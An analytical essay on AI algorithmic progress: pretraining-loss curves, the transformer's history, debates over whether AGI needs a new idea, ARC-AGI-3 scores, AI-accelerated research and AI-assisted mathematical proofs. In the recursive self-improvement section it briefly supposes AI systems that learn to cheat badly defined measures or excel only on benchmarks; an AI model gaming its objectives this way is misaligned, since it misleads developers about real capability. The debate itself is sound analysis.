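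Companies probably measure their progress over much shorter periods. Davidson (2026) guesses at the calculation, using invented numbers, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well. It reports a gain of about 3.3. Part of that gain comes from the extra compute, which makes the new methods look better. If the company ran the 2026 methods with its 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5. The distortion is modest over a single year but can be enormous over a decade of rapidly growing compute.

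In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware, so they can't get faster by adding compute. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. The average step made training only 4.4 percent faster, since $1.044^{82} \approx 33$. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that each one percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, and two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. This is a very good example for Hanson's argument, but the contest's rules favor small steps, because a design that helps only at great scale would never win.

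### OpenAI's loss since 2022

The studies above use public recipes, but the companies with the strongest models keep most of their methods secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published rare measurements of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the log-perplexity of models since GPT-3.5, measured before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

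Log-perplexity is the training loss, $-\log p$, averaged over the tokens in the sample. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.99}$, or 37 percent, for the correct token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40 percent), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 0.76 (47 percent).

In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's score to Astra's.

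Such a bend could come from a burst of new ideas or from a backlog of old ones. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues for the backlog. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to train larger models successfully, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its training problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together and then used computing capacity it had been unable to exploit, the loss would have dropped suddenly without a sudden insight.

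OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The figures from before 2026 are also consistent with a backlog. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

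Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers a further check. By a rough calculation from the numbers in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.027 a year from March 2023 to June 2024, by 0.016 a year from then until April 2026, and by about 0.04 a year from April to November, counting an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so only the changes in their pace can be compared. Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of two or three in the last period, without the long flat stretch or sharp bend in OpenAI's curve. If the whole industry had suddenly found better ideas, the two curves should look more alike, so the backlog probably explains much of the difference.

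Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have made the later models look worse and the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the whole shape could be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small.

Even a perfect measurement would not separate ideas from compute, because OpenAI plotted loss against time. The scaling law could convert the fall in loss into compute if we knew $L_0$, the floor that loss cannot go below. With an exponent of 0.1, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 17 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, 95 times if it is 0.5, and 750 times if it is 0.6. OpenAI says it doesn't know the floor, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same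 chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the strongest of their time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms now dominate the growth in capability. That suggests methods contribute more at the frontier than they did up to 2023, though neither man has published how much came from model design, data or reinforcement learning. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments.

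### Progress that pretraining loss misses

Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI models by their loss and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
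| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower index. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Researchers had known about both reinforcement learning and chain of thought for years, so the large gain came from combining them at scale. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning models gave about the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run.

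The two measures have even sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in its index nearly doubled in April 2024, during the years when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. METR found no matching acceleration in 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR researchers offered on December 5. Loss scores a model on one token at a time, while the benchmarks let it write many tokens before it answers, so a model can become much better at using those extra tokens without predicting any single one better. This hypothesis fits the table well.

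Counting ideas by pretraining loss will miss reasoning models, and counting them by benchmark scores may miss pretraining improvements that haven't yet affected the scores. Forecasters can't use either measure to predict which abilities will appear next. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would arrive at which loss, and he expects new ones between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

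### Could someone have invented the transformer in 2015?

The transformer is the strongest candidate for a large insight, at least by the size of its effect. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years before Google did. Many of its parts had already been published.

| Part of the transformer | Where it came from |
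|---|---|
| Attention | Translation networks by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 |
| Adam, the training method | Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, 2014 |
| Residual connections | Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, December 2015 |
| Layer normalization | Jimmy Ba and colleagues, 2016 |
| Attention between the words of a single passage | Several groups, 2016 |
| Several attention operations side by side | New in June 2017 |
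| Dividing the attention scores by a fixed number | New in June 2017 |
| Translation that relies on attention alone | New in June 2017 |

The last row made the main difference. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time, and each step needs the previous step's result, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 consecutive steps however many chips are available. Most earlier neural translation systems had added attention to a recurrent network like this. Google's researchers removed the recurrent network and kept the attention, so that each layer could process all the tokens at once.

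The scaling of attention scores in transformers shows how much a small idea can matter. A transformer scores how much attention one word should give another by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. With lists of 64 random entries of ordinary size, the score is typically around 8 or −8. The network then turns the scores into weights with exponentials. If two words score 8 and 0, the first gets a weight of $e^8/(e^8+1)$, or 0.9997, and small adjustments to the scores change almost nothing, so training stalls. Google's researchers divided every score by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The scores become 1 and 0, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the network can learn.

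The smaller transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" translated English into German better than Google's existing LSTM system, with about a seventh of the training compute. The advantage was therefore visible at once, and it grew as developers built larger models.

The dates in the table don't quite support a transformer in mid-2015. Plain residual connections came out in December of that year and layer normalization in 2016. Batch normalization and a more complicated kind of shortcut between layers were available as substitutes by May 2015, but using them would have been harder. By late 2016 all the components were available. That year a Google team used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in May 2017 researchers at Facebook published a translation system that kept attention and replaced recurrence with a different parallel method.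 With several groups so close, the transformer would probably have appeared within a year or two even without the Google paper that introduced it.

The invention looks easier in hindsight than it was. A designer who can include or leave out each of 20 known components has about a million possible networks to choose from, and in 2015 most researchers had good reason to think a network for language should read words in order. Choosing the right combination took judgment but no new theory, and Patel notes that deep learning has needed little new theory in the last decade and a half.

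The transformer was a very good recombination of methods known by 2016, but one of them, attention, was a conceptual breakthrough that didn't exist in 2013. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 352-fold gain for the transformer over a plain LSTM, so the figure may include some credit for attention and residual connections as well as for the recombination. Yudkowsky was right that one change could be worth more than all the others together. But Google published the design, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer, a year later, so the insight didn't give its inventors the kind of lead he had in mind.

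## Does AI still lack an essential idea?

The leading language models still use the transformer. Researchers disagree about whether developers can reach AGI by improving transformers and their training, or must first find another idea as important as attention.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks known methods are enough. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believes a hypothesis he wrote down around 2017 and named the Big Blob of Compute. It holds that clever new techniques matter very little and that progress depends on seven things:

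- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data and the range of subjects it covers
- how long developers train the model
- an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal
- normalization and conditioning, two ways of keeping the numbers inside the network stable

Amodei's main evidence is that broader data has produced broader abilities. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it predicted other kinds of writing poorly. GPT-2 learned from web pages on many subjects and began to generalize. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, because developers started with math contests, moved on to code and now train models on many kinds of task. He adds that scores rise with the logarithm of training time. If ten times as much training raises a model's score from 40 to 55 percent,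 another tenfold increase should raise it to about 70.

This also means that each equal gain requires ten times the resources of the last. According to *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year. That would refute the hypothesis if training had stayed as inefficient as it was, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

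Kaplan's explanation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that techniques hardly matter. Amodei could answer that many of the better algorithms are on his list, because residual connections keep numbers stable and filters improve the data. But the list is so broad that almost any improvement could be fitted to it after the fact. If "clever techniques" includes the design of the network, the hypothesis also has trouble explaining the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated was worth far more than all the other changes to methods between 2012 and 2023.

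The hypothesis makes one risky prediction, that no important ability should stay out of reach once developers have enough compute, broad enough data and a good way to score the answers. Anyone who thinks an idea is missing can try to name an exception.

### What the doubters think is missing

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, published a survey of 475 people, most of them at universities. Of the respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence of what academic researchers believed then, but weaker evidence about AI now, because the respondents answered before AI had solved any famous open problem in mathematics, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

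The percentage also doesn't show what to build. Several prominent doubters have said what they think is missing, some in much more detail than others.

Yann LeCun has given the most detailed proposal. He left Meta in 2025, saying that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling language models, and started AMI Labs. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the online magazine Transformer, describes his plan for a machine to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and how the machine's own actions would change that.

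His design for this is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Suppose a program hides the second half of a video of a tree in the wind. A model that predicts pixels has to work out where every leaf will be, which is impossible and mostly useless. A JEPA instead turns each half of the video into a list of numbers and predicts the second list from the first. During training, it can learn to omit the leaves from these lists and keep the trunk. The designers have to prevent the network from giving every video the same list, which would make its predictions perfect without capturing anything about the videos.

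JEPA is a real mechanism, and Meta has tested it. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 model moved objects it had never seen before on command. But Meta had trained the model on more than a million hours of video, and an 18-year-old has been alive for only about 158,000 hours. JEPA may be a better way to represent the physical world, but so far it hasn't made machines learn from as little data as people do.

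Rich Sutton argues, in Patel's paraphrase, that developers are scaling the wrong thing, because a machine with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built exercises to learn Excel or a web browser. Patel warns that Sutton might put it differently. Sutton wants machines that learn by trial and error from their own experience.

He can point to a working algorithm for part of this. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, and neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system does much the same thing. Suppose a chess program gives its position a 0.60 chance of winning, and one move later the new position looks like 0.40. It doesn't wait for the end of the game to learn from this. It moves the earlier estimate a little toward the later one:

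$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate for the first position falls to 0.58. Nobody has shown how to get from this rule to a machine that learns office work in a few days and remembers it. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, a term that is still a placeholder.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and cofounded OpenAI, calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalize much worse than people and that another hundredfold increase in scale would help but wouldn't transform what AI can do. He said his company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on the generalization problem but that he couldn't disclose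 the idea, so outsiders can't test it yet.

François Chollet has concentrated on measuring the gap, and cofounded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs contests in which programs solve unfamiliar puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that AI systems could still reason well only where their training had covered the necessary knowledge. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". The best entry had solved 24 percent of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of its puzzle test.

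Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, which stores explicit rules and facts as Cyc did. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far symbols alone could go. Their system, which has no neural network, searches for programs that turn each example puzzle into its solution and prefers the shortest one that works. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing on each. Together with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, so each could do something the other couldn't.

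That result supports Marcus, but the record was soon beaten. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 this year and that the winner scored 91.25 percent. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and adapting the model to each test while solving it, an explanation that is compatible with both sides of the debate.

Marcus also counts Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a convert. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman's bet that there is "another new architecture to find", which would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Altman said he would look for it with AI's help. The headline goes further than the quotation, because Altman was guessing that a large improvement exists and didn't say that AGI is impossible without it. He gave no hint of what the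 architecture would do differently, so his bet is about how big an undiscovered idea would be, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008.

### How much data people and models need

The best argument that something is missing concerns sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to become competent. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* has the most careful version. People hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, which at 16 waking hours a day makes about 210 million words by age 18. Developers train the strongest language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

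| Skill | A person's experience | A machine's experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | 10 to 100 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Driving | 50 supervised hours, as Florida requires (about 1,500 miles) | Over 200 million miles for Waymo, plus billions in simulation | Over 130,000 |
| StarCraft II, a strategy game | 23 years at the very most | 60,000 years for DeepMind's AlphaStar | 2,600 |

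The podcast's summary of the first row, "close to a million fold", is true only at the top of that row's range. The driving figure also overstates the gap, because a learner driver has already spent 16 years watching things move. If we count those waking hours and assume that Waymo's cars average 30 miles an hour, the ratio for real driving falls to about 70, whereas Dwarkesh Podcast puts it at 1,000 to 10,000. The gap is therefore smaller for driving than for language, but nobody disputes that it exists.

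Amodei agrees that there is a puzzle here but guesses that it doesn't matter. He points out that a language model starts from random numbers, while evolution has already shaped a baby's brain. Babies only minutes old prefer to look at shapes arranged like a face. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between a person's learning and the evolution of the species, and thinks comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

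Dwarkesh Podcast objects that evolution had nowhere to store so much learning. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, which takes two bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes. (The podcast's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte per letter.) A model with five trillion parameters takes up several terabytes, thousands of times as much. A genome could hold a learning procedure and some goals, but not a trained network.

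This weakens Amodei's reply but doesn't refute it, because a short description can produce a great deal of structure. But if evolution found a compact learning procedure that works on 200 million words, AI developers don't have it, and it would be the kind of idea that Sutton says is missing.

Sensory data probably doesn't explain the difference between how people and language models learn. A child may take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through sight, sound and touch, which would greatly shrink the data gap with language models. An objection raised on the Dwarkesh Podcast is that blind or deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else, and that deaf people who read and sign take in far fewer than 200 million words.

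Or the networks may simply be too small. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, roughly twenty times as many as a large model has parameters, and larger networks do learn more from the same data. The scaling law that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla shows how much this can help. It has separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

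When developers divide their compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. A network with infinitely many parameters would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. Developers could then cut the data by a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5. Dividing even the smallest estimate of the language gap, 50,000, by 8.5 still leaves a factor of almost 6,000.

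This argument is strong, though the law describes one way of training networks and nobody has measured it at infinite size. The argument implies that people learn by a method that follows a different curve, and that enlarging today's models won't reach that curve.

Amodei also points out that a trained model adapts very well when a user gives it a million tokens of new material. But developers who want a model to keep a new skill usually have to train it again, which takes far more examples and expert help than an educated person needs to learn, for example, another programming language. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, each skill requires at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and scoring rules, and reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

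Whether AI needs to close this gap depends on what people want from it. A company can train a model once and run billions of copies, so inefficient training hardly matters if the model will do everyone's accounts. It matters more where there is little data to learn from. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the example of psychotherapy, where nearly all conversations are confidential. It also argues that skills have to adapt as the world changes. Top StarCraft players seem to have learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, while AlphaStar kept playing as before.

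The same post raised the question of why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field. That was a fair challenge in November 2025, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that a model can make discoveries despite poor sample efficiency in training. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a model that learns less efficiently than humans doesn't qualify. It might qualify under a definition based on performance alone.

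### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how efficiently a machine learns something new. The test consists of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. People with no preparation solved all 135 games.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people try each game for the first time, and the second-best sets the standard. The score for a level is then

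$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. If the human needs 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Trying everything therefore earns almost nothing.

Every model tested at the launch scored below 1 percent, and in May ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores of only 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's shared set-up gives every company's model the same minimal software, while the other column shows results with the developer's own software.

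| 2026 | Model | Shared set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

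OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as the start of the AGI era, and critics pointed to the lower number. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* took its title from that complaint. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a task.)

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model in the shared set-up carries only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

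Memory mattered much more than effort, the OpenAI setting that lets users choose how long the model reasons before it acts. In the shared set-up, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With OpenAI's software, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

The Next Web's title is therefore misleading, because the software didn't contain any strategy for the games. Some software does, such as a set-up that people built by hand for one game in a test with Duke University. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game with the set-up, and zero on a game they hadn't prepared for. Chollet rules out such software, but in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that every customer can use and nobody developed for the test, as long as the company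 reports them and the cost. OpenAI's memory settings meet that rule, so the 99.9 percent fairly measures what the whole system can do. The 62.7 percent measures how well the model decides what to write down, which is also a skill, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

The test also bears on sample efficiency. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected that even winning machines would need many more actions than people. With OpenAI's software, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. So a model trained on vastly more data than a child receives can learn a small new game from less experience than a person needs. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that models learn well within a session.

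Astra's way of playing doesn't quite match what either side expected. It worked out the rules of each game, wrote them in a compact notation it had invented, and used it to plan. Marcus has long said that machines need explicit rules of this kind, but here a neural network produced them without anyone adding a symbolic component.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Mike Knoop, its other cofounder, said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had written at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not move the goal. Its reasons are sensible, since the games are short, follow fixed rules and always have an answer. A year earlier, ARC Prize thought that new ideas were necessary. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained Astra, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it found one.

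According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to measure an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas.

### Could AI find the missing idea?

Patel, who had stressed for years how badly models learn, argued in November 2026 that if AI can do AI research, it might not matter much whether an idea is missing. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

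Patel starts from mathematics, where AI has done best on problems with checkable answers. He concedes that AI has not yet shown it can ask deep questions or start new fields, which are a large part of what mathematicians value. But he thinks AI companies need much less of that, because they want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can find out by testing it. In his view, the transformer came from connecting published ideas and trying combinations, which AI now does with great persistence.

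There is already evidence of faster research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the findings of an 11-week examination. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It tentatively credits about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

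The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and says the figure falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

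Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate the speedup from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Contributors there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that each researcher's output at least doubled, provided that the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

All of this shows faster research in directions that people have chosen. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly assists them, though METR found signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

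Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that defining a good measure is most of the work of building AGI, and that a program optimized for a bad measure will learn to cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures exist, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that general improvements show up everywhere, as the transformer did when it spread from translation to images.

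Patel's answer works well for ideas that help at a small scale, because AI can test thousands of them with little compute. But the transformer's advantage looked modest in small experiments. If the next such idea also looks modest at first, AI researchers will need good judgment about which ideas to test at a large scale.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks that the returns are too small for AI to keep speeding itself up. In Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A simplified version of the calculation shows what that means. Suppose AI becomes good enough to double the research effort, and this leads to $r$ further doublings, each of which leads to $r$ more. The total is

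$$1 + r + r^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

doublings, as long as $r$ is below 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to an $r$ of 0.1 to 0.2, so one doubling would grow to 1.25 at most and then stop. At 1 or above, the process would never run out.

In a follow-up, Naam gives an example of weak returns: OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. The measure is crude, because the experiments may have improved and the supply of chips may have limited how many they could run. In September, five weeks before METR reported a doubled pace, Naam wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. A single doubling doesn't refute him, since a weak loop would produce one too. A second doubling in 2027 without a matching increase in chips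 and staff would be much harder for him to explain.

Naam doubts that running more copies of an AI will supply the missing ideas. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents working in parallel solve many problems faster but help less and less on the hardest ones. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but Naam replies that this number doesn't measure how much each agent contributed. He thinks AI will need conceptual breakthroughs to keep improving itself, and that parallel agents are worst at producing them.

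Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, separates engineering from research in a similar way. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to be superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years, because speed and cost are easy to measure. He thinks AI may also automate the choice of network design and training data for the present kind of model in two or three years, but he doesn't expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature". He expects AI to get very good at improving the current recipe, and good ideas for a new one to become more valuable.

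In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, asks how far transformers with reinforcement learning are from the best learner anyone could build on a chip. If they are close, a million automated researchers will soon use up the remaining improvements. If they are far, those researchers could spend years refining a method that never gets near the best one. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at Thinking Machines, expects a more ordinary obstacle. Each new model amazes people for about a month, and then they run into its weak points, such as poor judgment or failing to check its own work.

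Schulman points out that a model can write far more code than a person without making its user a hundred times as productive, because its weak points still hold up the work. He thinks this cycle of amazement and disappointment may repeat more often than people expect. Of these weak points, poor judgment is the most serious problem for Patel's argument. An AI can rely on the result of an experiment it runs, but it first has to choose which idea to test, and if it chooses badly, it will waste computing power.

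In the same discussion, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, describes a worse case in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training exercise but fails to carry those skills over to real work. He thinks this is unlikely because models already generalize to some extent from reinforcement learning.

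## What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about insight?

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether AI can supply what people call insight, because mathematicians named their hardest problems long before any machine could attempt them and can check a proposed proof step by step. In March 2026, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, explained why his field prizes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him as saying that mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", unless somebody found a new connection between two unconnected areas. A new type of mathematics would be a conceptual breakthrough, while a new connection might need only a new combination of known methods. Eight months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved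 the hypothesis.

### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI solved another famous problem first. The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to design aircraft, apply Newton's second law to fluids. They treat a fluid as continuous, ignoring its molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup. A real fluid can't do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations stop describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

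On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a blowup. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force pushes it, and a vortex spirals inward, getting thinner and faster while its energy stays finite.

A simplified calculation shows how this is possible and why it is hard. Suppose a fluid contains a series of swirls, each half as wide as the last and twice as fast. Energy depends on volume times the square of the speed, so each swirl has 1/8 × 4, or half, the energy of the one before. The total energy is finite even though the speed has no limit. Each swirl also turns in a quarter of the time, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. But the fluid's acceleration and friction both become eight times as strong at every stage. The outside force has to make up any mismatch between the terms in the equation, so unless they cancel almost exactly, the force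 also grows without limit, which the official problem doesn't allow.

Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already done much of the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their technique, which adds up infinitely many layers that each behave well but whose sum contains a blowup. Most specialists were relying on computer simulations instead. By 2023 the pair had produced a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with a force that wasn't smooth. OpenAI's agents appear to have found a way to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

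So people came up with the plan, which was missing a step, and OpenAI's staff also directed the search for that step. On September 1 they told some groups of agents to prove that blowups never happen and others to prove that they can happen. About 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's Codex program to pass each group's most useful findings to the others. The successful group had the proof 88 hours after the first launch, after its agents had written about 130 billion tokens.

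OpenAI had started after hearing rumors about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were using several companies' models on the same family of problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

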